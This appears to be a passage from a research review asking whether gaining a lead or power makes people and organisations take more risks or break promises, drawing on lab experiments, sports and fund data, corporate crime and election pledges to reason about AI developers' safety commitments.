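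Another line of research claimed that posture alone could produce the effects of power. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported in 2010 that people who stood or sat in an expansive pose took more risks and had higher testosterone. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a larger sample. Their participants said they felt more powerful, but they took no more risks and their hormones did not change. Katie Garrison and Brandon Schmeichel describe their own attempt in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They published their methods and hypotheses in advance and recruited enough people to detect an effect on risk-taking half as large as the original. They found no such effect, and participants in the expansive poses felt slightly less powerful than the rest. These failed replications are strong evidence against the claims about posture but weaker evidence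 about power itself, because holding a pose does not give a person control over anything.

Khademi and colleagues' experiment is a better test, with about 1,630 online participants and three measures of risk-taking. For the first, participants rated their own willingness to take risks on a scale from 1 to 7. Their choices in the other two affected what they earned. In one, they pumped up ten balloons on a screen, gaining a point with every pump but losing that balloon's points if it burst. In the other, they chose repeatedly between a fixed sum and an even chance of winning $7.

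Power raised the self-rating by 4%, from 4.28 to 4.45. It had no significant effect on the balloons or the lottery, although the researchers calculate that they had an 88% chance of detecting even a small effect. The increase in the self-rating came mostly from the groups in which the hypothesis was easiest to guess.

The tickets were worth about ten cents each, and the person who handed them out could not keep any. Even so, in an earlier trial of the same method, people with this power rated their feeling of power at 5.2 out of 7, against 2.6 for people who only watched. If feeling powerful makes people take risks, a difference that large should have been enough to produce the effect.

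Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Kusev, in *How decision-makers' sense and state of power*, found that power affected risk-taking with real money. They let some of their 359 Polish working adults judge another person's writing and decide whether that person deserved a reward. The others learned that someone would later judge them in the same way. Everyone then made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Those with power chose the riskier lottery 5.8 times on average, compared with 5.0 times for those awaiting judgment.

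The choice of comparison group may explain why the two studies disagree. In the lottery-ticket experiment, Khademi and colleagues compared people who had power with onlookers whom nobody was going to judge. Sekścińska and colleagues had no such neutral group, so their result may have come from people becoming cautious while they waited to be judged, with power itself having no effect. If powerlessness produces caution, an AI developer that takes the lead would take more risks only if it had previously felt powerless.

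The consequential measures therefore give little support to the idea that power by itself makes people reckless. They also do not test how far power lowers a person's estimate of a danger, which the case of the overconfident leader depends on. Anderson and Galinsky did address this, but with measures that are open to demand effects. Bendahan and colleagues also cite Fast and colleagues (2012), who found that power makes people overconfident. In the worked example, the leader gave up the safety work only if it put the danger at less than half its true size. Power could make people more optimistic on average without lowering their estimates nearly that much.

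### Seeing from another person's side

A frontrunner might also break a promise because its leaders no longer imagine how their decisions look to the people who bear the risk. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), in which Galinsky and colleagues asked participants to recall either having power or being subject to it, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads as quickly as they could. Participants could draw the E so that it read correctly to someone facing them, or so that it read correctly from their own point of view and looked backwards to everyone else. Of those who had recalled having power, 33% drew it from their own point of view, compared with 12% of the others.

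The experiment had fewer than 60 participants. Ebersole and colleagues repeated it in Many Labs 3 (2016), which reran a set of well-known studies with students at many universities. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the replication failed and found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking.

Even if the replication had succeeded, the original result would have been weak evidence about executives who set safety policy. Drawing an E backwards shows whose viewpoint came to mind first in a task where speed mattered and nobody stood to lose anything. An executive who has months to consider a safety policy, and staff who will object to it, has many more chances to think of other people.

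### What leaders said and what they then did

Bendahan and colleagues came closer to testing whether people break a commitment. In their second experiment, they asked business students at a Swiss university how a "responsible leader" should divide money with a follower. The students answered before anyone knew who would lead. About 81% chose a default that gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, 16% chose 90 points each, and 3% chose a selfish option that gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. The researchers told everyone these results before the game began.

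They then appointed 168 leaders, who divided points between themselves and their followers in fifteen anonymous rounds, with every 100 points worth $2. Followers had no say and could not retaliate. Each leader had one follower for the first five rounds. The researchers then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders more power in two steps. These leaders had three followers from the sixth round on, and from the eleventh they could also choose a new option that gave them 250 points and left each follower with 10. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original options throughout.

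Most leaders who gained power violated their own stated standard. Excluding the few who had endorsed the selfish option from the start, 19% of those with extra power made no selfish choices in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the others. About 52% of those with extra power chose selfishly at least half the time, compared with 20% of the others.

Every leader began with the same power, so the experiment can compare their behavior before and after some of them gained more, which is hard to do with AI developers. The estimated probability that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 39% among leaders who gained power and from 14% to 15% among those who did not. The first increase was 18 percentage points larger than the second.

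These leaders had given an opinion about how a leader should act but had not promised to act that way. More than half of those who gained no power also acted against their opinion at least once. Much of the gap between what people said and what they did therefore had nothing to do with gaining power.

### Changed values or a bigger prize

Leaders who gained power also gained new opportunities, which makes the result harder to interpret. With one follower, a selfish choice earned the leader 50 extra points, and the follower lost 60. With three followers, the leader still earned 50 extra points, but each follower lost only 20. An option added in the last stage raised the leader's possible gain to 150. The probability of choosing selfishly in every round rose from 20% to 25% when leaders had more followers, and from 25% to 39% when they had the new option, so most of the increase came when the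 possible gain became larger.

Bendahan and colleagues favour an explanation in terms of conscience. In their model, a leader who takes an amount x gets a benefit of

L + lx − g(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where L is the leader's starting payoff, l is the gain for each unit taken, n is the most that the social norm allows, and g(p) is the psychological cost of each unit beyond the norm. They assume that this cost falls as the leader's power, p, increases. A leader goes beyond the norm when l is greater than g(p).

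If guilt grows in proportion to the amount taken, as it does in this formula, a larger prize makes no difference to whether a leader breaks the norm, so only a fall in guilt would explain the change. But people may also feel guilty about breaking a norm at all, however little they take. A leader who feels that way might refuse to do it for 50 points and agree for 150, even if their sense of guilt had not changed. The results fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the leaders' values changed or their incentives did.

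In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues separately varied the number of followers and the number of options for 162 leaders, who each made one choice. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran nearly the same game with 149 leaders. The table gives the proportion of leaders who chose a selfish option. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model.

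| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Extra followers mattered as much as an extra option in the original experiment, but only the extra option mattered in the later one, and that option carried the larger prize. Its effect was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back leaders from very small sessions, whom they had excluded because those sessions offered less anonymity. They suggest that leaders who could identify their followers may have been less selfish.

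Giurge and colleagues also tested directly whether power changed leaders' values. After leaders learned how many followers they would have, but before they divided any money, they worked through three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The leaders ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and the researchers scored how far they relied on general principles rather than self-interest or convention. The average score was 39 out of 100. Leaders with three followers scored about six points lower than leaders with one, although the dilemmas were unrelated to the game and no money depended on them.

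A larger prize cannot explain that result, which makes it the best evidence from these experiments that power changes how people think about right and wrong. But although having more followers made leaders reason in a less principled way, they did not take noticeably more money. Giurge and colleagues found some signs of an indirect effect through moral reasoning, but these disappeared when they controlled for more of the participants' characteristics.

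Bendahan and colleagues suggest an experiment that keeps a leader's options towards one follower exactly the same but gives the leader power over other people as well. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, neither a larger prize nor a smaller harm could explain it.

A frontrunner might also keep demanding from others what it no longer does itself. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) reported in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* that people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly than others did and also cheated more. In 2011, Stapel admitted fabricating data in other work. Journals retracted more than fifty of his papers, though not this one, and researchers still cite it. Khademi and colleagues, for example, list it among the studies that connect power with immoral behaviour. Citations don't verify the data, however, so the idea that leaders apply a double standard needs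 support from research that didn't involve Stapel.

### Does power corrupt or amplify?

Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that power works like caffeine, strengthening whatever is already in a person. On that view, power makes selfish people more selfish and conscientious people more conscientious. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt implies instead that it makes most people worse, including honest ones.

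If power amplifies the traits people already have, the public should care most about the character of whoever takes the lead in AI, and an executive who kept burdensome promises while behind would probably keep them once ahead. If power corrupts, good character offers less protection, and outsiders need a way to enforce the promises no matter who is in charge.

Average effects cannot distinguish between the two readings. If a group contains more selfish people than conscientious ones, its average conduct gets worse on either reading. Wei and Jiao found that power correlated at 0.18 with approach behaviour that harms nobody, such as innovation and speaking up, and at 0.11 with the harmful kind, such as cheating and aggression. This does not settle the question either, because the same people may have become more helpful in one respect and more aggressive in another. To distinguish between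 the readings, researchers have to measure people's character first, then give them power, and see whether it affects different characters differently.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of working adults and in an experiment where participants could take points from a shared pool, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The amplification reading predicts this reversal, which is hard to explain if power corrupts everyone. Bendahan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in which power led to more selfish behaviour among people who treat relationships as exchanges than among people who feel responsible for others' needs.

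Risk-taking shows a similar pattern. A few days before their experiment, Sekścińska and colleagues asked participants how much influence they generally had over other people. Power led to riskier choices among those who had reported medium or high influence, but made no difference to those who had reported little.

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment suggests the opposite. Several weeks before the game, the researchers measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not reduce the effect of gaining power. The leaders also played another game first, which measured how selfish they were, and selfish leaders did not deteriorate significantly more than others when they gained power.

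The researchers measured leaders' testosterone from saliva and found that power had more than twice as strong an effect on those with high levels as on those with low levels. This is amplification of a kind, but power made both types of leader more selfish, and no group in the experiment behaved better for having it.

Neither side has decisive evidence. DeCelles and colleagues found the clearer pattern, but they studied the feeling of power, which they induced with a prime in their experiment. Bendahan and colleagues gave people real control over real money, but only 72 leaders gained power, a small sample for detecting whether honest people respond differently from dishonest ones. Moral identity and honesty are also different traits, since someone who rarely lies can score well on honesty without thinking of themselves as especially moral.

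Circumstances may also determine which trait or motive a powerful person acts on. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes a model by Hirsh and colleagues in which power removes hesitation, so that powerful people act on whichever impulse is strongest. They follow cues from the situation when those are strong, and their own inclinations otherwise. Bendahan and colleagues' leaders had two strong cues that conflicted, a norm that nearly everyone had endorsed and a cash payment for breaking it. An AI company with a published safety policy and a profitable model waiting for release is in much the same position.

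Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty predicted how leaders behaved before they gained power, but not how much they changed afterwards. Similarly, a developer that behaved well while it was behind might behave better than its rivals would at the start of its lead, but its conduct might then worsen by as much as theirs would.

### Secure and insecure power

Most of these experiments remove the constraints that powerful people normally face. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' game were anonymous, and nobody could dismiss them, sue them or publish what they had done. The researchers suggest that future games include a risk of getting caught, with heavy losses for leaders who are. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson expected power to have different effects on people who must answer to others. The heads of AI companies must do so, so the game probably overstates how far they would go for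 a comparable reward. But the rewards that tempt them are far larger than the $59 that leaders earned on average in the second experiment.

Keltner and his colleagues also expected the effects of power to depend on how secure it is, and this may be the most useful idea for AI, where the lead changes every few weeks. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) found that people with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power, while among people without power, those in secure positions took more risks. This could explain why, as Khademi and colleagues note, two of their studies with consequential measures found no overall effect of power on risk-taking.

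Selfish conduct may follow the opposite pattern. The title of one study that Wei and Jiao pooled, by Kim, Shin and Lee (2017), ends "the stable powerful are unethical, the unstable powerful are not". If both findings hold up, a frontrunner with rivals close behind would be more likely to break a promise to wait for safety tests, because it might lose the lead by waiting. A frontrunner that felt secure could wait without fearing for its lead, but would be more tempted to drop promises that mainly protect other people, such as promises to share the benefits of its technology or submit to outside control.

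## Field data on rank and risk-taking in contests and markets

Athletes, racing drivers, fund managers and chief executives have far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory. Their rank also changes over time, so researchers can compare how the same people behave when they are ahead and when they are behind. Most of these data measure risk-taking rather than whether people keep promises, but a developer that drops a safety commitment is usually accepting a risk it had said it would avoid.

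People often call a company "leading" whether it is far ahead, narrowly ahead or just behind. A competitor that is far ahead can make a serious mistake and still come first. One that is narrowly ahead can lose first place if a rival just behind it makes a single good move. Based on public evidence, Anthropic was narrowly ahead in December 2026, with OpenAI and Google just behind.

### Targets, survival and spare resources

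James March and Zur Shapira gave the best-known account of how position affects risk-taking, in a 1987 article on managers and a 1992 formal model. They argued that people's willingness to take risks changes with what they focus on: a target they want to reach, the point at which they would be ruined, or resources they can spare. People below a target gamble to reach it, while people just above it play safe to avoid falling below it. Those far above it take more risk again because they can lose a good deal and still meet the target. People focused on ruin become more cautious as it gets closer.

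*Aspirations or survival* describes four randomised experiments on this theory. In one, participants focused on a target were more likely to choose a risky option when below it than when above it.

The theory does not cover what someone already in first place will aim for. In *The Liability of Leading*, Elizabeth Boyle and Shapira studied champions on the American quiz show Jeopardy! and found that leaders kept their attention on their target, while followers' attention shifted between their target and survival. Shapira told HuffPost in 2011 that many people in front "focus on what they have right now", and that this can lead them to take excessive risks to stay on top.

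In the show's final round, contestants bet some of their winnings on one question, and how much the leader should risk depends on the size of the lead. If the leader has $20,000 and the nearest rival has $9,000, the rival can reach $18,000 at most, so the leader can bet nothing and be certain to win. If the rival has $15,000 and could reach $30,000, the leader has to bet more than $10,000 to be sure that a correct answer wins. A narrow lead can therefore make a large bet sensible, although betting all $20,000 would still be excessive.

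### How large a lead has to be

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, worked out when a leading fund should reduce its risk. In their model, each fund chooses how widely its returns will vary, up to a fixed limit. Greater variation carries no penalty and does not change the average return, and only the fund that finishes first wins anything. A leader with one rival should always cut its risk to zero, but a leader with several should do so only if its lead is large enough, because one of the rivals is likely to get lucky.

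Suppose, for illustration, that n rivals are level with each other, the leader is ahead by a, and each rival's remaining return follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A leader that takes no risk wins only if every rival falls short, which has the probability

Φ(a/σ)ⁿ,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares this with the leader's chances if it takes as much risk as its rivals.

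| Lead (a/σ) | Rivals | Chance of winning with no risk | Chance of winning with as much risk as rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 63% |

With two rivals, the leader should keep gambling when its lead is small and stop when its lead is large. March and Shapira predict the opposite, that people just above a target will be careful and people far above it will be bold. The two accounts assume leaders want different things. A competitor that only wants to finish first has nothing to gain from risk once it is far ahead, but one that wants to extend its lead can use its spare resources to gamble.

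### Funds that are far ahead

Investors tend to move their money into the mutual funds that did best over the calendar year. Chen and colleagues found that the top 5% of funds grew by nearly 12% from new money the following year. Managers therefore compete in something like an annual tournament, and researchers can see who is ahead in June and how much risk each fund takes afterwards.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility (how much their returns swing) more than funds that were ahead. The usual interpretation is that managers who were behind gambled to catch up.

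Two later studies cast doubt on this. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns and found that the difference disappeared. Volatility estimates based on monthly returns are imprecise, because half a year contains only six of them, and biased when one day's return helps predict the next day's. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, pointed out that shares tend to become more volatile after they do badly, so a fund that is behind can become riskier even if its manager does nothing. They used funds' holdings to separate this effect from managers' decisions, and found that shares the funds already held accounted for most of the change in risk.

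Chen and colleagues then ran a much larger test with daily data, covering 58,419 fund-years from 1999 to 2022. They compared each fund's volatility in the second half of the year with its volatility in the first half. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year reduced their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle. Nearly all of this difference came from the top 5% of funds, which cut their volatility by 1.9 points more than the middle group. The average fund's volatility was 20%, so even the larger reduction was modest.

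The result fits the model's prediction that only a large lead makes a leader cautious. It might also explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since trailing funds can seem to take more risk by comparison when the leaders take less. But funds in the bottom fifth also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points more than the middle group. The model does not predict this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who were doing badly feared losing their jobs.

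*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. It found that both the best and the worst fifth of funds at mid-year increased their volatility relative to their peers, and the worst increased it most. Gadgil and Andrews suggest that the best managers are secure in their jobs and want to profit from further gains. Hedge fund managers usually receive a share of profits above a benchmark, so a manager who is ahead still has a lot to gain.

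The hedge fund evidence is weaker in one respect because Gadgil and Andrews had only monthly returns. Busse's objection therefore applies to some extent, although they adjusted for changes in how strongly one month's return predicts the next. The increase in risk-taking among top performers also varied from year to year and appeared mainly in a few investment styles. Still, the contrast with mutual funds suggests that a large lead makes competitors careful only when they have little more to gain. An AI frontrunner that expected a longer lead to bring far more revenue or influence would have a reason to keep taking risks.

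Timing could weaken the comparison further. The mutual funds that were furthest ahead cut their risk more as the end of December approached. AI development has no agreed finishing date, so a frontrunner has less reason to think its lead is safe.

### A narrow lead under threat

In weightlifting, researchers can observe the risk a competitor chooses separately from the result. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts and must announce the weight before every attempt. The best successful lift of each kind counts towards the final score. A heavier weight would raise the score more, but the athlete is also more likely to fail and gain nothing.

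Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different ranks within the same competition. Athletes took the least risk in first place. The weights they announced rose steadily from first to sixth place and then fell, and below seventeenth place they were no different from the leader's. Athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than when they were in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler statistical methods gave a difference of only 0.7 to 0.9 kg, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

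Genakos and Pagliero also measured the gaps between neighbouring weightlifters at all ranks. A threat from behind made the athletes more careful. Those with a rival close behind and nobody close ahead announced weights 1.2 kg lighter than those with close rivals on both sides, while those with a rival close ahead and nobody close behind announced weights 1.2 kg heavier.

Racing drivers seem to take more risks to protect their rank than to improve it. In a 2007 study of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, Matthew Bothner, Jeong-han Kang and Toby Stuart found that drivers crashed more often when rivals were crowded just behind them in the season's standings. Crowding from behind had a stronger effect on crashes than the chance to overtake somebody ahead.

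Later racing studies support this only in part. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) found that NASCAR's playoff races had more accidents than its other races. A driver's rank relative to the leader helped predict accidents in the run-up to the playoff, but not once it began. *Study suggests race car drivers who are similar in age and stature* (Yirka, 2018) reports that Formula One drivers are more likely to collide with rivals of similar age and ability, at least in good weather. Henrich Greve, who writes about research on organisations, adds that such collisions are especially common between drivers near the top of the rankings late in the season.

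Crashes measure risk-taking less directly than announced weights do. A driver may crash because of distraction or someone else's mistake, and a collision between two cars does not show which driver took the risk. The sports also differ in what a threatened competitor has to do. A weightlifter can protect a lead with an easy lift, which adds to the score, but a driver who slows down for safety loses position.

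An AI developer with a rival close behind is usually in the same position as the driver, because each week of extra testing gives the rival time to catch up. The developer would be more like the weightlifter if customers or regulators punished accidents so heavily that careful testing was the best way to stay ahead.

Pressure may also impair a leader that intends to be careful. Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes were about ten percentage points less likely to lift a given weight when ranked first than when ranked sixth. Adjusting for tiredness barely changed this gap, and athletes also did worse at more prestigious competitions, which suggests that pressure hurt their performance. A frontrunner in AI could likewise keep its promise to test a model but do the tests badly.

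### Just behind

The weightlifting results also suggest that competitors become a little more careful when they reach first place. Athletes announced 0.4 kg more when they were second than when they were first, a difference of about a tenth of the usual increase between attempts. This was the largest difference between any two neighbouring ranks. The next largest was between third and fourth place, where moving up one rank wins a medal. Athletes therefore took the most risk when it could win them a valuable prize, and less when the prize was out of reach.

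The fund studies contain less about this position, because they mostly compare the top and bottom groups with everyone in between. But Gadgil and Andrews show that the worst-performing hedge funds increased their volatility more if investors could withdraw their money within a month. Funds that borrowed were less inclined to increase risk when they were below their previous peak, perhaps because lenders limited them. An underdog in AI may likewise be most reckless if it needs a quick success to keep its investors, and more careful if its backers can restrain it.

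### Chief executives after acclaim

Acclaim can change how executives behave even if their company gains no lead over its rivals. Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied American chief executives who had won prestigious business awards. Executives often win these awards after their company has done unusually well, and its performance would probably decline afterwards anyway, so the researchers compared the winners with similar executives who had not won.

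The winners' companies performed worse after the award than they had before it, and worse than the matched group. The winners also took more pay and spent more time on outside activities, such as sitting on other companies' boards and writing books. Earnings management, in which executives adjust the profits they report, became more common.

The same people behaved differently after their status rose, so a change of personnel is not needed to explain these results. Malmendier and Tate compared the winners with similar executives, which makes it unlikely that the winners would have changed as much without the award. But it is hard to tell whether their values or their incentives changed. An award may persuade executives that they deserve special treatment, but it also gives them more bargaining power over pay and leads investors to expect better results. In March and Shapira's terms, an executive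 who was comfortably above the old target may be below the new one, and adjusting the accounts is one way to appear to reach it.

### What each study implies for the three positions

| Evidence | Far ahead | Narrowly ahead | Just behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weightlifters (Genakos and Pagliero) | No separate estimate | Less risk, especially with a rival close behind | More risk, most of all around sixth place |
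| NASCAR drivers (Bothner and colleagues) | Fewer crashes when no rival is close behind | More crashes when rivals crowd from behind | A weaker effect from the chance to overtake |
| Mutual funds (Chen and colleagues) | Less risk | About the same risk as the middle group | No separate estimate |
| Hedge funds (Gadgil and Andrews) | More risk across the top fifth | More risk across the top fifth | No separate estimate |
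| Jeopardy! champions (*The Liability of Leading*) | No separate estimate | Attention on the target, with a danger of excessive risk | Attention shifts between target and survival |
| Award-winning executives (Malmendier and Tate) | Worse results and more self-serving conduct, if acclaim resembles a secure lead | No estimate | No estimate |

Only the mutual fund data separate large leads from small ones with a big sample and a precise measure of risk. They suggest that the United States, which is months ahead of China, has more reason for caution than Anthropic, which has OpenAI close behind. But fund managers could take on extra risk without lowering their average return. In AI, accepting more danger often lets a developer move faster, which makes risk more tempting at every rank.

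### Who bears the risk

A weightlifter who attempts too much loses only their own medal. Racing drivers mostly endanger themselves, though they can injure others. Fund managers gamble largely with their clients' money, and Gadgil and Andrews warn that hedge funds have become large enough for their risk-taking to affect wider financial markets. A catastrophe would hurt an AI company's executives too, but most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

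The caution in these studies is mostly about losing one's own place or income. A mutual fund that is far ahead reduces its volatility because a few bad weeks could cost it the year's new money from investors. A frontrunner in AI with the same motive would try to avoid a scandal that drove away customers, but it would have much less reason to avoid a danger to outsiders that nobody could trace back to it.

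Evidence of boldness is therefore more relevant to AI than evidence of caution. If drivers risk injury to hold their position, a company that would bear only part of the harm has even more reason to take dangerous risks. Executives who care strongly about not harming others might be more careful than this suggests, but contests in which competitors mainly risk their own prizes cannot show how many would be.

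Hedge fund data give little support to the idea that making decision-makers share the losses curbs their risk-taking. Gadgil and Andrews found that the link between poor performance and greater risk-taking was weaker when managers had their own money in the fund, but mainly because successful managers with a personal stake took more risk, not because unsuccessful ones took less. Managers with a stake share in the gains as well as the losses, as do AI executives who own stock in their companies.

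## Field data on rule-keeping and promises after success

A competitor can take more risk without breaking a rule or a promise. Data on companies, households and political parties are more relevant to safety commitments, because researchers have directly counted crimes, dishonest acts and broken promises. Most of these studies compare actors at different levels of success, and few follow the same actor as it rises.

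### Crime among successful companies

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were more likely to break the law when they performed above their own aspirations or above outsiders' expectations. They did so though a company that is doing well has less need to break the law and more to lose by it. Beating outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect on prominent companies.

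Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of 'What Have You Done For Me Lately?'* reports that the researchers searched databases, fifty American newspapers and the website of the *Corporate Crime Reporter* for illegal acts between 1990 and 1999. They called a company prominent if it appeared on *Fortune* magazine's yearly list of most admired companies. Prominent companies committed 382 of the 469 acts, or 81%, but that figure means little without knowing what share of the companies were prominent. If four-fifths were, prominent companies broke the law about as often as the rest, and if half were, more than four times as often. The case that success leads to crime therefore rests on the researchers' statistical comparison, not on this count.

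Newspapers may also pay more attention when an admired company misbehaves. In *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, a survey of 2,110 Americans, respondents judged the same misconduct less acceptable and more harmful when a high-status person committed it. If editors feel the same way about companies, prominent ones will seem to commit more crimes than they do. Likewise, a commitment broken by the leading AI company will probably get more coverage than one broken by a company in fifth place.

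Mishina and colleagues explain their result by loss aversion and hubris. People expect a company that has done unusually well to do so again, and if it can't, its managers may cheat to avoid disappointing them, which would be a change in incentives. Or managers may come to believe after a success that they can get away with more, which is closer to the overconfidence that psychologists have looked for in the laboratory. Under either explanation, crime should be more common after good results. But crime can also produce the good results, since a price-fixing scheme may raise profits for years before anyone exposes it.

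### Conformity in the middle

Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman's *Middle Status Conformity* (2001) restates an older idea in sociology, that people in the middle of a status order follow convention more closely than those at the top or bottom. Those at the top are confident that others will accept them whatever they do, and those at the bottom expect rejection anyway, but those in the middle could lose their place by seeming odd.

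Phillips and Zuckerman tested the idea on Silicon Valley law firms and investment analysts. Middle-ranking law firms were the least likely to take on family law, which their corporate clients considered unsuitable for such a firm. Middle-ranking analysts were the least likely to tell investors to sell a share. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) presented the finding about analysts as part of the reason Wall Street analysts so seldom report bad news.

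An analyst who recommends selling a stock annoys the company, but may well be giving honest advice. High status gave analysts the freedom to depart from convention, and some used it to be more candid than their colleagues. A frontrunner that feels secure might use the same freedom to drop a safety practice that the rest of the industry follows, or to adopt a stricter one that its rivals think excessive. Companies in the middle would copy whatever had become normal. On this theory, the eleven companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did may have been following convention, and would follow it just as readily if it became weaker.

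This is consistent with Mishina and colleagues, because every company in the S&P 500 is near the top of American business. It also fits the finding that weightlifters took the most risk around sixth place. Judges score a lift by its weight, so a lifter in the middle of the field loses nothing by seeming unconventional. AI developers face both kinds of judgment, since benchmarks rank their models while customers, regulators and potential recruits judge whether they seem responsible.

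### Whether richer people behave worse

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence that advantage makes people less ethical. In two of its seven studies, observers at Californian road junctions graded cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-graded cars were more likely to cut in front of other vehicles at a four-way stop and to drive past a pedestrian waiting to cross. In the laboratory, people who rated their own social class higher were more likely to overstate their score in a dice game with a cash prize. Participants who had compared themselves with people at the bottom of society took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, against 0.60 for those who had compared themselves with people at the top.

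Piff and colleagues favoured an explanation based on values. Upper-class participants viewed greed more favourably, which statistically accounted for part of their dishonesty. If that explanation were right, a company whose executives grew rich from its lead might come to care less about its promises, even if keeping them cost no more than before.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, found the opposite in a Dutch city. Dressed as postal workers, they delivered envelopes addressed to a man named Joost to 180 rich and 180 poor households, as if by mistake. People could see through the thin envelopes that they held a card from Joost's grandfather and a gift of €5 or €20. Half the gifts were cash and half were transfer orders that only Joost could use. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million,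 compared with €27,000 for the poor ones.

| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer order | 86% | 48% |
| Both together | 81% | 38% |

The transfer order was worthless to anyone but Joost, so a need for money cannot by itself explain why fewer poor households sent it on, but money worries did seem to matter. The share of envelopes that poor households returned fell by about eight percentage points with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After Andreoni and colleagues allowed for this decline and for the distance to the nearest postbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer order. When the researchers offered €20 for posting an envelope, poor households posted 60% and rich ones 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

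The two sets of results differ partly because they measure different things. A car is a poor guide to its driver's wealth, and a traffic fine is less of a burden to a rich driver. Returning an envelope takes the same few minutes in any household, although those minutes are harder to find when money is short.

The larger reason is that Piff and colleagues' findings have not held up. In the pedestrian study, only 13 cars had the highest grade and only five had the lowest. Discover reported that the psychologist Gregory Francis thought it implausible that all seven studies would produce a significant result. One of them, a hypothetical salary negotiation in which participants could mislead a job candidate, had a 55% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If the other six had the same chance, all seven would detect a real effect of that size less than 2% of the time.

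Jung, Vosgerau and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a plan published in advance, and found no effect. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, repeated the negotiation as part of a project with 33,536 participants. People of higher social class were slightly less willing to mislead the candidate in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland.

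Batruch and colleagues also found that, in the same three countries, people of higher social class scored higher on entitlement and narcissism, as earlier psychologists had claimed, but were no more willing to deceive. This makes it harder to infer conduct from attitudes, so if a frontrunner's executives become arrogant, that is only weak evidence that the company will break its word.

None of these studies followed people as they became rich. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* also found that people in higher-status suburbs returned more lost letters, but the difference was associated with education and occupation and had no consistent link to economic resources. A sudden gain in wealth might therefore do little to make people more honest. The closest evidence of change over time is that poor Dutch households returned fewer letters late in the month,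 which suggests that a shortage of money weakens good conduct more than having plenty does.

### What happens to election pledges

Political parties resemble AI developers more closely. A party out of office publishes a list of promises, gains power on a known date, and then has a few years to keep them. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed et al., 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties in government at least partly kept a clear majority of theirs. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that politicians try to keep their promises.

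According to the earlier manuscript of the study (2016), which covers 18,743 pledges, the researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could gather evidence on whether it had come true. "We will cut income tax to 15%" would qualify, but "we support fair treatment for all" would not. They then searched laws, decrees and budgets for that evidence. Seven researchers who independently judged the same 40 pledges agreed 93% of the time on whether a party had kept each one fully, partly or not at all.

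| Parties in government | Pledges checked | At least partly kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
| United Kingdom, one party with a majority | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, one party without a majority | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |

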